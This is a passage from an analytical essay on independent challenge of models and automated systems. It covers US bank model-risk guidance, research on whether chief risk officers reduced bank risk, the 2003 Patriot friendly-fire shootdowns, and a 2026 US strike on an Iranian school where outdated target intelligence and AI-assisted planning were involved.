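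Supervisory criticism does not guarantee that a bank will fix its problems either. Supervisors criticised Silicon Valley Bank's management of interest-rate risk in November 2022, four months before it failed, and the Federal Reserve's review concluded that they had not pushed the bank hard enough to act. Even so, the regulators could have dropped the annual cycle and the paperwork for minor models while keeping the passages on pay and authority. Those passages dealt with pressure on reviewers, which was the problem at JPMorgan, and put little burden on banks.

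### AI that the guidance leaves out

SR 26-2 covers traditional statistical models and AI, except for generative AI, which produces content such as text, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks on its own. The regulators left these out because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". A credit-scoring formula falls under the guidance, but a language model that reads an applicant's documents and recommends a decision does not. Banks have to choose controls for the excluded systems under their general risk management.

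The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* accepts that the old rules fitted language models badly but objects that the regulators offered no replacement. It points out that AI agents often work in chains, so one agent's mistake becomes the next one's input. A validator who tests each agent separately can miss these errors. A bank that buys its language model also depends partly on the AI company's own reviewers, and it may be unable to judge their independence.

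The three agencies promised in April to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future". In July, the consulting firm CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned, and there was no sign of it by early December. Examiners had already begun asking about AI in routine examinations by June, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026).

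In November the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework for assessing banks' use of AI, which it calls "Super Intelligence", the administration's new term. The framework bases the level of control on what could go wrong and how much the system can do without a person, so a simple program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft documents. Systems with more serious consequences may warrant more independent validation. But Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that the framework creates no new expectations for banks, and that a bank may adapt the independence of its reviews to each use. A reviewer can therefore cite the framework as good practice but not as an obligation.

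Britain has kept more of the structure that the US dropped. The Prudential Regulation Authority's principles on model risk took effect in May 2024 for banks that use their own models to calculate capital. One of the five principles is independent validation, and each bank must make a named senior manager accountable for model risk. A validator therefore knows whom to warn, and that person can't later deny responsibility for the model. Singapore's central bank proposed guidelines in November 2025 that would cover generative AI and AI agents at all financial institutions. Large international banks may therefore have to keep formal reviews for their foreign operations whatever US regulators decide.

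### How far risk officers trust their own numbers

Chief risk officers also differ in how far they want calculation to replace judgement. Of the 15 whom Mikes studied, eight were "quantitative enthusiasts", who favoured calculation, and seven were "quantitative skeptics". Both attitudes could lead to influence. The eight officers most involved in strategy included four from each group.

An enthusiast builds judgement into the model's design, which leaves little to argue about when a figure reaches the chief executive. At the four banks where enthusiasts had the most influence, executives used such figures to compare businesses and decide where to invest. This approach makes advice consistent and hard for a powerful manager to override, but it also hides the assumptions from the people who act on them. Managers whose bonuses depend on a figure also have a reason to influence how the bank calculates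 it.

A sceptic uses simpler models and adds judgement afterwards, in front of the executives. One told Mikes that you should compare a model's results with what you expected, and look inside the model when a result surprises you, before it goes wrong. The four influential sceptics drew on some three decades in the business and often went out into their organisations to find problems that no model measured. Their advice leaves more room for discussion, but it depends heavily on one person's experience and is harder for others to check.

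The type of business explains part of the difference. The strongest enthusiasts came from banks with large investment-banking operations, which had years of market prices to work with. Sceptics were more common at banks that made large loans to companies, each with its own circumstances. A chief credit officer at one such bank warned that a model could discourage people from looking closely at a borrower's accounts.

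All 15 officers agreed that models could manage market risk (the danger of losses from changing prices) and regarded this work as routine. Yet JPMorgan's market risk model failed five years later. General scepticism would not necessarily have helped, because the risk manager who called the $6.3 billion estimate "garbage" was also being sceptical of a model. An executive could guard against both misplaced trust and misplaced scepticism by asking a risk officer which figures they have overridden in the past year, in which direction, and what happened afterwards. The direction matters because an officer who overrides only bad news is no more useful than one who never overrides anything.

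Mikes finished the interviews just before the credit crisis and thought it too early to say which approach had worked better, so the study can't show whether either kind of officer made a bank safer. Mikes did identify a weakness that the enthusiasts would soon face. Banks had built most of their models between 1998 and 2006, when credit conditions were very favourable, and struggled to find modellers who had worked through several downturns.

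## Did banks with risk officers take less risk?

Researchers have since compared many more banks than Mikes did, including how they fared in the 2007–2008 crisis, and their results conflict. Banks that gave their risk managers high rank and pay lost somewhat less on bad days. Banks that appointed a risk officer only because the law required it don't seem to have become safer, although there were very few such banks. In the years around the crisis, banks with risk officers built up larger holdings of new and complex derivatives.

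### Rank, pay and bad days

Tail risk is the average loss on a bank's shares on the worst 5% of trading days in a year, or about 12 or 13 days. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2013), the average bank's shares fell by 4.7% on those days.

They examined 72 US bank holding companies (companies that own banks), which together held 78% of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007. For each year from 1994 to 2009, they searched company filings for six facts:

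- whether the company had a chief risk officer
- whether that person was an executive officer
- whether that person was among the five best-paid executives
- the risk officer's pay as a share of the chief executive's
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had worked in finance
- whether that committee met more often than the average one

They combined the six into an index, using a statistical method that gives more weight to facts that tend to go together. The index therefore measures how much power the risk officer had, as well as whether the company had one. The companies had a risk officer in 81% of the yearly records, but the officer was among the five best-paid executives in only 21%.

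Banks with a higher index had lower tail risk the following year. Ellul and Yerramilli controlled for size, profits, loans and other features, and measured the effect of raising the index by one standard deviation, roughly the distance from an average bank to one in the top sixth. Tail risk was 5.4% lower when they compared banks with one another, and 13.2% lower when they compared each bank with itself in other years. The average loss on a bad day would fall from 4.7% to between 4.1% and 4.4%, a modest improvement.

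The crisis is a better test than the calm years because share prices reflect only the risks that investors know about, so a bank full of doubtful mortgages could look safe until 2007. Banks with a higher index in 2005 and 2006 had about 11% lower tail risk in 2007 and 2008, and fewer bad loans. It is less clear what their risk managers had prevented. These banks appeared to hold fewer of the riskier mortgage securities, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled more flexibly for bank size.

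A cautious board may both avoid risky business and pay its risk officer well, so the officer may not have caused the lower risk. Ellul and Yerramilli found some support for this explanation. Banks that had suffered most in the Russian debt crisis of 1998 had weaker risk management afterward, and did not strengthen it more than other banks. Comparing each bank with itself over time removes the effect of a permanently cautious culture, but a board that becomes more cautious might sell risky assets and promote its risk officer in the same year. The researchers ran further tests and concluded that such changes could not explain the whole result, though they admitted that the two explanations are very hard to separate. The index also combines facts about the officer with facts about the board's committee, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement was due to the officer.

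### Reporting to the board or to the chief executive

*Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) compared shareholders' returns at 372 North American banks from July 2007 to December 2008. Shareholders of the 47 banks with a risk officer on the executive board did no better than shareholders of the other banks.

For 85 of the banks, mostly larger ones, the researchers could also find out whom the risk officer reported to. Banks whose officer reported directly to the board of directors had returns 24 percentage points higher than otherwise similar banks, while those whose officer reported to the chief executive had returns 28 points lower. The average bank in this group lost 26% of its share value, so the difference associated with reporting to the board was nearly as large as the average loss.

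That result is too good to take literally, because only seven banks had an officer who reported to the board and only six had one who reported to the chief executive. If one of the seven banks' shares had done 50 points worse for an unrelated reason, the group's average would have been about seven points lower. The researchers' explanation is plausible, since a chief executive chasing growth may not want the board to hear warnings. But boards that ask risk officers to report to them may also differ from other boards in ways that protect a bank, and Aebi and colleagues had no good way to rule this out.

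The pattern was similar for the board's risk committees. Having a committee was associated with returns about 31 points lower, but each meeting it held in 2006 was associated with returns about five points higher. On these figures, a committee had to meet seven times a year before the bank's returns were higher than they would be without one, and the typical committee met four times. A board whose risk committee rarely meets may have set it up for show.

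The risk officer at a large US bank must now report directly to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee, under rules that stem from the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 law that overhauled US financial regulation.

### Banks that had no choice

The same rules helped researchers separate the effect of risk officers from the tendency of cautious banks to appoint them. Listed banks with at least $10 billion in assets had to set up a risk committee by July 2015, and those with at least $50 billion had to appoint a chief risk officer by January 2015. A compulsory appointment is not evidence that a bank has become more cautious. Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2019) used this change to study 94 banks from 2005 to 2015 in *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*.

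Their main method was difference-in-differences. It compares the change in risk at banks that had to appoint an officer with the change over the same years at banks that already had one. Events that affect both groups equally, such as the end of a crisis, then cancel out. Risk in this case means volatility, the typical size of the daily swings in a bank's share price. These invented figures show how the method works:

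| | Volatility before | Volatility after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks that had to appoint an officer | 2.5% | 1.4% | −1.1 points |
| Banks that already had one | 3.0% | 1.5% | −1.5 points |

Volatility fell in both groups, but it fell by 0.4 points less at the banks that had to appoint an officer. Under this method, the estimated effect of the appointment is therefore an increase of 0.4 points.

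The researchers' actual estimate was also an increase of 0.4 points, which is large compared with the median volatility of 1.7%. The officers probably didn't cause it. Difference-in-differences assumes that, without the law, risk would have moved in parallel in the two groups. But during the crisis, risk had risen more at the banks that already had officers, so it had further to fall afterwards. When the researchers left out 2008 and 2009, the increase was no longer statistically significant.

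The small sample is a bigger problem. Only four banks had to appoint a risk officer, and the researchers compared them with 19 that already had one. If the appointments had cut risk by 5%, Ellul and Yerramilli's lower estimate, a comparison this small could easily have missed the effect.

The other method, regression discontinuity, compares banks just above a legal threshold with banks just below it. A bank with $10.5 billion in assets is much like one with $9.5 billion, except that the law requires the larger one to have a risk committee. If risk drops suddenly at $10 billion, the committee is the likely reason. Balasubramanyan and colleagues found no such drop. They could not run the test for risk officers because only three suitable banks were near the $50 billion threshold. Their evidence about committees, which 14 banks had to set up, is therefore much stronger than their evidence about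 officers.

*Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk*, published in the *Journal of Banking & Finance* in 2024, likewise reports no evidence that committees or officers affect risk. The researchers summarised it in *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023). They extended the data to 2018 and analysed it in 120 ways, varying the method and the measure of risk. Risk was significantly lower in 3% of these analyses (about four) and significantly higher in 14% (about 17), and the rest showed no significant effect. With a 5% threshold for significance, chance alone would produce about three results in each direction, so the four in the law's favour are about what chance would produce. The 17 in the other direction come from analyses that reuse the same banks, so they amount to far fewer than 17 separate findings.

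### How a risk officer might add to risk

Sociologists Pernell, Jung and Dobbin studied 157 large US banks between 1995 and 2010 for *The Hazards of Expert Control* (2017). They found that banks with chief risk officers expanded their use of new, complex and little-tested derivatives. They propose two reasons.

One explanation is that the officers were not trying to minimise risk. Many wanted to maximise risk-adjusted return, the profit a bank earns for each unit of risk. Suppose position A earns 6% and its value typically swings by 10%, while position B earns 12% and swings by 16%. B earns 0.75 per unit of risk and A earns 0.6, so such an officer prefers B, even though the bank can lose more on it. The officer may also regard unused room under a risk limit as waste. If the limit allows losses of $100 million and the bank's positions could lose $60 million, the unused room is $40 million.

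Pernell told Newswise that risk officers had "rebranded themselves" during the boom of the 1990s, when banks questioned whether they needed powerful risk managers. The officers argued that a wide margin for error did nothing for shareholders, and they saw derivatives as a way to take risk up to the permitted limit. This surprised sociologists who study compliance, since professionals who handle regulation usually exaggerate the danger of government penalties to make their own work seem more important. In a talk described in UC Irvine's *Be Careful What You Regulate* (2015), Dobbin argued that risk officers instead promoted their ability to satisfy the law while taking their firms to that limit.

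The other reason may be what psychologists call moral licensing, in which people who have done something good feel freer to behave badly afterwards. Pernell and colleagues suggest that organisations can do the same. When a bank creates a senior post for risk, its trading managers may assume that somebody is already dealing with the problem and police themselves less carefully.

The figures on derivatives fit both explanations, but banks may also have hired risk officers because they already planned to trade more derivatives. Ellul and Yerramilli found stronger risk management at banks with larger derivatives businesses, as we would expect if this were true. Telling the three explanations apart would take information from inside the banks. If the officers' aims were to blame, derivatives should have grown most under officers whose pay depended on profit. If licensing was to blame, trading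 managers should have made fewer checks of their own after the appointment, whatever the officer wanted.

Derivative holdings are also an imperfect measure of risk, because a bank can use derivatives to protect itself as well as to gamble. In Ellul and Yerramilli's data, banks that traded more derivatives had very slightly lower tail risk, all else equal. Balasubramanyan and colleagues also found no significant increase in derivatives at the four banks that had to appoint a risk officer.

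### Why the studies disagree

Ellul and Yerramilli covered almost the same years as Pernell and colleagues but appeared to reach the opposite result. The main difference is that Pernell and colleagues recorded whether a bank had a chief risk officer, while Ellul and Yerramilli also measured the officer's rank and pay. By 2008 every bank in Ellul and Yerramilli's sample had a risk officer, under a broad definition that included some chief credit and compliance officers, so the remaining differences in the index came from the officer's position and the board's committee. A bank could therefore count as having a risk officer in Pernell and colleagues' study and still score poorly on the index.

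Balasubramanyan and colleagues counted any executive whose title contained the word "risk" as a risk officer. They could not tell from company filings whether that person had the right experience or real access to the board. They also found that the word "risk" appeared about 170 times in the average bank's annual filing in 2005 and 322 times in 2015. It is easier for a bank to write about risk and create titles than to give an officer the power to stop a profitable trade. Bank Director's *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer?* (2012) pointed out that JPMorgan had both a risk officer and a board risk committee when its London traders lost $6 billion.

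Whether a bank wanted the advice probably matters too. Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues examined this for board committees in *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?* (2026). Banks that set up a committee because of Dodd-Frank took no less risk afterwards. Banks that had already chosen to have one had lower tail risk, although their share prices were more volatile overall. Among these earlier adopters, banks whose committee members knew more about risk also had fewer bad loans. Committee chairs interviewed at 14 banks described active monitoring rather than a rubber stamp, but regulatory business took up about half of their meeting time.

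Risk committees that banks form voluntarily are not always useful, however. Balasubramanyan and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Hines and Peters, who looked at financial institutions that voluntarily formed risk committees between 1994 and 2008 and concluded that the effect was largely symbolic. Banks that volunteer may also be better run in other ways, so their results don't show what a committee would do at other banks.

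The timing matters too, because the data used by Ellul and Yerramilli and by Aebi and colleagues include the crisis, when bad decisions were expensive and a good risk officer had a lot to prevent. The banks that had to appoint officers under Dodd-Frank did so in a calmer period, while regulators were also imposing stress tests and limits on trading, so the new officers had less left to improve.

Average risk is also a questionable test of whether a risk officer helps. Balasubramanyan and colleagues point out that closer attention to risk might show one bank that it had taken too much and another that it had taken too little. If the first cut its risk by 10% and the second raised its risk by 10%, both would be better off but the average would not change. Only the link between an officer's power and smaller losses on bad days avoids this objection, and part of that link probably exists because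 cautious banks give their risk officers more power. Giving someone the title probably achieves little by itself, while real power probably helps by somewhat less than the 5–13% that Ellul and Yerramilli estimated.

### Lessons for advice about models

None of these figures measures the value of explaining a model to an executive. A chief risk officer also sets limits on lending and trading, plans for losses and deals with regulators. The researchers did not record whether an officer had described a model's weaknesses or changed a decision by doing so. Mikes also found that people with this title do different jobs, which an average across banks combines.

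Share prices are also a poor measure of an adviser's effect, because they respond to interest rates, rumours and the economy. An adviser might improve a hundred lending decisions without any detectable change in the share price.

The finding about power is easier to apply, because it doesn't depend on what the officer was advising about. Standing is already one of the conditions for effective challenge, and an organisation can check for it before hiring anyone. The organisation should ask whether the intermediary can reach the board without going through the executive who wants to use the model, and whether that executive influences the intermediary's pay.

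Organisations should also consider what goals they give the intermediary. A risk officer who wants the highest return within the limits will look for ways to take more risk. An intermediary whose success depends on how widely staff use a model will look for more places to use it, including some where it has had little testing. The Dutch intelligence officers were under similar pressure to make predictions acceptable to managers.

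Licensing is the most worrying possibility and the least certain. Doctors who know that an informaticist has tested the sepsis alerts might examine patients less carefully when no alert appears, and loan officers might stop questioning a score because a validator has approved it. The bank studies don't show that this happens with models, and even in banks licensing is only one explanation for the growth in derivatives.

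An organisation could test for it cheaply. Before the intermediary starts work, and again a year later, it could sample outputs that proved wrong and count how many the decision-makers had questioned at the time. Suppose the model made 100 errors in each year, and staff questioned 40 of them before the appointment and 25 after it. The intermediary would have to catch at least 15 of the 75 errors that staff did not question, or more errors would get through than before. The sample includes only wrong outputs because staff should question a model less often if the intermediary has made it more accurate.

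## Advising commanders on automated weapons and AI-assisted targeting

A bank can keep a model out of use for months while reviewers test it, but military advisers rarely have that long. The crew of a missile battery may have about a minute to decide whether to fire. On the first day of the war with Iran in February 2026, US forces struck more than 1,000 targets with the help of AI software, as O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. At that pace, a commander can use advice about a system's limits only if somebody gave it beforehand. Patriot missiles shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, and missiles hit an Iranian school in 2026. In both cases, people had noticed an underlying fault well before anyone died.

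### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is a US Army system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. Its software classifies each object the radar detects by features such as speed, height and flight path. In automatic mode, it also launches interceptors unless a crew member stops it. The Army wanted this mode because a crew under heavy missile attack would have no time to consider each target.

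During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March 2003 a battery in Kuwait mistook a returning British Tornado for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and killed both crew. On 2 April the Patriot system classified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, and its pilot, Nathan White, died in the shootdown. Between the two incidents, a US F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot radar that had locked on to the aircraft, but nobody was hurt.

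The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry found that several faults together led to the loss of the Tornado. The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered weapons from all over the world, although the threat from Iraq was much narrower. The Tornado's identification signal had probably failed. The battery's main communications equipment was still on its way from the US, so the crew had little information from other radars. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and their training had covered typical threats but not how to recognise a false alarm.

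The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in a summary published in 2005. It counted nine engagements of ballistic missiles in a campaign in which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With so many friendly aircraft and so few missiles, even a tiny error rate is dangerous. If the software mistook one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would report about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones, and nearly a third of the reported missiles would be friendly aircraft. If the enemy had fired 900 missiles, the same error rate would make fewer than one in 200 reports false. These figures are only illustrative, because many of the 41,000 flights never came near a Patriot, but they show why automatic firing could suit the war that Patriot's designers had in mind and be a bad choice in Iraq.

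### Why the crews didn't know

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, studied the shootdowns after the commanding general at Fort Bliss, then the home of the Army's air-defence school, asked for help in 2004. In *Patriot Wars* (2017) and earlier papers, Hawley explains that operational tests had already shown that the software misclassified objects. Developers did not fully correct the fault in later versions, and the Army did not account for it in crew training or commanders' procedures. Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991 had also encouraged crews to trust the system.

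The Defense Science Board described a second fault of this kind. The signals meant to identify friendly aircraft had performed badly in many training exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had made sure they were properly fixed.

Testers and exercise staff had found the limits, but crews went to war without knowing them. The Army had people to write the test reports and people to run the training, but apparently nobody whose job was to pass the test findings to the trainers. A short briefing before the invasion could have covered the test results, how few missiles Iraq was likely to fire, and how many friendly aircraft would be overhead.

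Such advice is much harder to apply once the fighting has started. Paul Scharre recounts in *Army of None* (2018) that, after the first shootdown, commanders told batteries to keep their launchers on standby so that the system could not fire by itself. This precaution worked only while everyone remembered that the system would fire if its launchers were made ready in automatic mode. On 2 April a battalion headquarters saw what looked like a missile and ordered a battery to make its launchers ready. The software was still in automatic mode, so the system fired.

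The board recommended giving operators more control. Hawley thought this would achieve little without better training, because a person who has watched a screen for hours with nothing to do is poorly prepared to overrule the system at the last minute. He also criticised the Army for drilling crews in fixed routines and moving people on before they became expert. An adviser can warn a crew that some tracks labelled as missiles are really aircraft, but the crew still needs the skill to identify them.

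### The Army's new AI officers

The US Army has since created a career field for officers who could provide this kind of knowledge. DefenseScoop's *Army creates AI career field, pathway for officers to join* (2025) reports that the field, 49B, dates from 31 October 2025. Officers with a few years of service could apply between 5 January and 6 February 2026. Those selected were due to move into the field by 1 October and complete the transition the following year. The Army did not say how many officers it wanted. On that timetable, the first officers are only now starting, so there is no record yet of how commanders use them.

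The U.S. Army's *Army establishes new AI, machine learning career path for officers* (2025) mostly describes how officers in the new career path will put AI to use. They will receive graduate-level training and practical experience in building, deploying and maintaining AI systems. Their tasks include speeding up battlefield decisions, improving supply and maintenance, and fielding robots. The announcement does not assign them a duty to test a system independently or to tell a commander when not to rely on it.

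Some will probably do so anyway, since an officer who has built models knows many of the ways they fail. Bank regulators' three conditions for effective challenge are expertise, independence and standing. These officers should have the expertise, but their independence is more doubtful because they may be asked to judge systems that they built or now maintain. Their standing will depend on their rank and on whether they attend the commander's planning meetings. The Army has also described their purpose as accelerating the use of AI, so an ambitious officer has little reason to recommend switching a system off.

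The Army could correct this with a small addition to the job. Before an operation, a 49B officer could tell the commander under what conditions each system has failed in tests or exercises, and how likely those conditions are this time. The officer would also need access to the test reports, which may be the harder part if a contractor holds them.

Other new posts in the Army overlap with this one. According to DefenseScoop, the Army created the role of robotics technician in 2025 to give brigades and special forces groups an expert in autonomous systems, whose duties include teaching soldiers about AI. In June 2025 the Army also commissioned several executives from technology companies, including Meta and Palantir, as lieutenant colonels in the reserves to serve as "senior advisors". Such executives know the technology well, but one who advised the Army on a current or former employer's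 product would not be independent by the standards banks use.

In Britain, a 2024 Ministry of Defence directive on dependable AI requires defence organisations to appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who answers for whether their AI meets the ministry's rules. This role is closer to that of a bank's reviewer. It makes a named person responsible for a system's approval and oversight, but does not give commanders an adviser during operations.

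Commanders have long had legal advisers. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, requires states to provide them. The US has not joined the treaty, but it places military lawyers at each level of command where officers select targets, as Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* explains. A lawyer can tell a commander whether a strike would be lawful if the intelligence is right, but someone else has to establish whether it is.

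### What civilian-harm advisers did

The US military had begun to employ people for part of that work. After a series of strikes killed civilians in Iraq and Afghanistan, Congress passed a law in 2019 ordering the Pentagon to reduce such deaths. The Pentagon launched the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response programme in 2022. NPR's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) describes how the programme's teams worked with commanders planning strikes. They helped check that targets were military sites, compiled "no-strike" lists that included schools and religious buildings, and reported where civilians were concentrated. They also suggested smaller or more precise weapons, which could let a strike go ahead with less danger to people nearby.

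*The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) describes a US programme that called for mapping the presence of civilians in real time and analysing the risks in depth before an attack. A new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence supported the work. Wes Bryant, one of its senior advisers, had selected targets for special operations, so he knew the job of the people he advised. Human Rights Watch (2026) lists such teams among the safeguards US forces had added in recent years, along with the use of several intelligence sources and confirmation that a target is lawful before anyone approves the strike.

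These advisers, who were not AI specialists, checked a list of targets against evidence that the people who drew it up might not have used. Such a check remains useful whether an analyst or a program produced the list.

Allam reports that the Trump administration ended the programme in 2025. NPR reports that the teams were cut by 90% and cites a US official as saying that Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, had one person left on this work. The same official said that commands were paying for analysts out of their own budgets to do what the Pentagon had once planned centrally. Some checking therefore continued beyond that single post, though it is hard to say how much.

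Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary who made the cuts, wanted fewer restraints on commanders. Shortly after the war began, he criticised "stupid rules of engagement" and said they interfere with winning.

### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children. Iranian state media put the toll at 182.

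The building had once belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces. Between 2013 and 2016, the Iranians fenced it off from the base, opened separate entrances and painted a sports field on the asphalt. Just Security notes that the school had been online for years and that commercial satellite images showed the changes. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which supplies information on targets, still classified the building as part of the base.

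The Pentagon had not released the findings of its investigation by 26 November, almost nine months after the strike, according to O'Connor, so the account below comes mainly from officials who spoke anonymously to journalists. In March, *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, by Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore, reported the military's preliminary findings that US forces had hit the school by accident while attacking the base, probably because their information was out of date.

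Two kinds of warning came before the strike, the first about the site itself. According to press reports cited in a July 2026 letter from 25 U.S. senators, an analyst noted in 2019 that the site seemed to have become a school, but entered the remark in a digital tool that was not connected to the database officers used to develop targets. Staff reviewed the site several more times in later years, and nobody updated the database.

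The second warning was general. According to Common Dreams, which summarises a CNN investigation, senior officers received messages that the intelligence behind the target list was years old and "needed to be re-vetted". Two of CNN's sources said that commanders went ahead out of "expediency", because they did not want to delay the lists. *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (袁, 2026), which covers the same investigation, adds that Pentagon leaders kept pressing junior officers for targets, so analysts first updated the entries for missile launchers, aircraft and other mobile threats. When the war began, many lower-priority entries, including the school's, were still out of date, some by ten years.

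The commanders therefore got the warning that was easier to dismiss. The warning that information was old applied to much of the list, so they could not tell from it which entry was wrong or what they might hit. A warning that a particular building was now a school would have been very hard to ignore, but that information stayed in the wrong tool. Kent's complaint about strings of trivial "possibles" applies here too.

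A US official spread the blame more widely, telling CNN that the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes, as Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence*. This is compatible with the account of ignored warnings, because an error that an analyst made in 2016 can still reach a commander in 2026 who has the chance to catch it.

### What the Maven system contributed

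US forces used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence from many sources, to plan the campaign. Senior officials said the Pentagon used it to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Their statements do not show that Maven selected the school as a target.

Officials who have discussed the cause mostly blame people. Just Security reports that investigators were examining whether an AI-assisted mapping system had made the error, although officials considered this unlikely. In a Semafor article summarised by Newser, former military officials blamed analysts for missing changes in satellite images, and for overlooking the school or never entering it in US databases. But O'Connor refers to reports, which cite US officials, that over-reliance on AI was one of the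 causes.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. If Maven received a record that labelled the school as a naval building and displayed it correctly, the software had no fault in the usual sense, but officers could still have relied on it too much. Just Security suggests that such a system may give an old mistake a false appearance of analytical confidence. A list that software has just assembled looks up to date even if some entries are ten years old.

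To settle the question, the Pentagon would have to publish what officers saw on their screens. If the age of each record appeared beside the target, they had the information they needed to doubt the target. If they saw only a location, a priority and a suggested weapon, the design hid the most important limitation, the age of the records, which would also have made automation bias more likely.

An intermediary could have raised this without understanding Maven's algorithms, by asking how old the newest evidence was for each target and what the software did with a target whose evidence had expired. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent such harm and so don't get them. Lewis also warned that AI that copies existing military tasks can speed up existing mistakes, many of which begin with an unchallenged assumption.

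### Would an adviser have prevented the strike?

The Pentagon hit a school within about a year of removing most of the people who checked for them. Current and former officials told Allam that the civilian-harm programme would almost certainly have reduced the number of civilians harmed over the past year. That is plausible over thousands of strikes, but it is a much weaker claim than saying the programme would have saved this school.

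To do that, an adviser would first have had to examine this target. One person could not have examined more than 1,000 targets properly, and even a full team would probably have started with those where a strike looked most dangerous to civilians. The team might not have reached a building listed as part of a naval base until late in its review.

The adviser would then have had to recognise the school, which was probably the easiest part, given the painted walls and the playground. Satellite images from December 2025 showed people apparently playing in the school's yard, according to 袁. Several earlier reviews had failed to correct the record, but an analyst checking whether a base is still active can look at the same image and miss the building next door, while a civilian-harm adviser starts by asking who else is there.

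Finally, the commander would have had to listen. Senior officers had already gone ahead despite warnings in two databases, but a person with a photograph of a playground is more persuasive than an automatic message. The advisers also had an accepted way to act on their findings, by putting the school on a no-strike list.

If the adviser had a 70% chance of succeeding at each of these steps, the chance of succeeding at all three would be about 34%. If a lone adviser had only a 10% chance of reaching the target in time, the overall chance would fall to about 5%. These percentages are invented, but they show how the cuts could have made the strike considerably more likely even if a full team would probably have failed too.

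The programme's history is another reason for caution. It began in 2022, but the school stayed on the target list until 2026, so having advisers somewhere in the Pentagon did not correct the record. This does not prove much, because the programme was not yet fully operational when the administration stopped it, and its staff may never have reviewed Iranian targets.

US doctrine already required an outside check by a military lawyer, but Just Security points out that a lawyer who relied on the agency's old classification would not have discovered the error. A second reviewer who reads the same database as the first adds little. The reviewer needs a separate source, such as a recent image, a local map or the school's own website, and enough time to look at it.

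The standing to object may have been the hardest thing for advisers to secure. Cohen recounts that, in 2025, the Defense Intelligence Agency contradicted President Trump's claim that US strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear capabilities. The assessment angered the White House and Hegseth, and the agency's director, General Jeffrey Kruse, later lost his job. Whatever the reason for his dismissal, an adviser deciding a few months later whether to hold up a target list would have known about it.

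In a July 2026 letter, Senator Tim Kaine asked the Pentagon to explain by 14 August what formal procedures let analysts report a concern about a target, and what then happens to the target. The answer matters at least as much as the number of advisers. If the 2019 remark had automatically suspended the target until someone resolved the concern, one analyst would have been enough. A rule could also require a named commander to sign for each target with expired information, because signing for a particular building that nobody has checked for ten years is harder than ignoring a warning about a whole list.

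### A thousand targets in a day

More than 1,000 targets in 24 hours is about one every 86 seconds. The pace later fell, but the US struck over 13,000 targets in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review the intelligence behind each strike, and that mistakes will follow.

If an adviser needs two hours per target to find recent images, check local sources and write down a conclusion, a full review of 1,000 targets would take 2,000 hours. Working ten-hour days, ten people would need 20 days and one person would need 200. In the senators' account, the administration spent weeks planning the war, so a team of ten might just have finished in time if the list had stayed the same, but one person could not have.

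Advisers don't have to review every target equally, however. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 are fixed sites with information more than five years old, and a first look at a current image takes 15 minutes. Checking them all would take 50 hours, or one long day for five people. If one in 200 has become a civilian building, they should find about one. The commander could decide whether to delay 199 lawful strikes by a day to avoid hitting that building.

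Delaying a strike for review is often too dangerous when the target is a missile launcher, which may move within the hour and fire at US troops, possibly the commander's own. This is the best argument against adding advisers. Advisers may also be too cautious if their superiors blame them for every civilian death but never for a launcher that got away. The RAF's wartime scientists avoided some of this problem because they worked directly for a commander who wanted to win. A civilian-harm adviser could likewise be responsible for offering a workable alternative with each objection.

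A commander has some reason to include a building in the opening attack, because the enemy may evacuate it once the first bombs fall. But if the building has stood in the same place for years, there was time to check it before the war. Analysts had sensibly updated the mobile targets first. The mistake was to strike the lower-priority sites on the same schedule, before anyone had finished checking them. Commanders could have attacked the updated targets on the first day and held back the rest.

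It is also unclear how much the speed achieved. By July, according to sources cited by Axios, the head of Central Command was reporting that the list of designated targets in Iran was mostly exhausted. The war was still going on in November. Feldstein thinks leaders have confused the speed and scale of strikes with military victory. A commander could not have known all this in February, but should have been able to say what would be lost by waiting a day to strike the less important targets.

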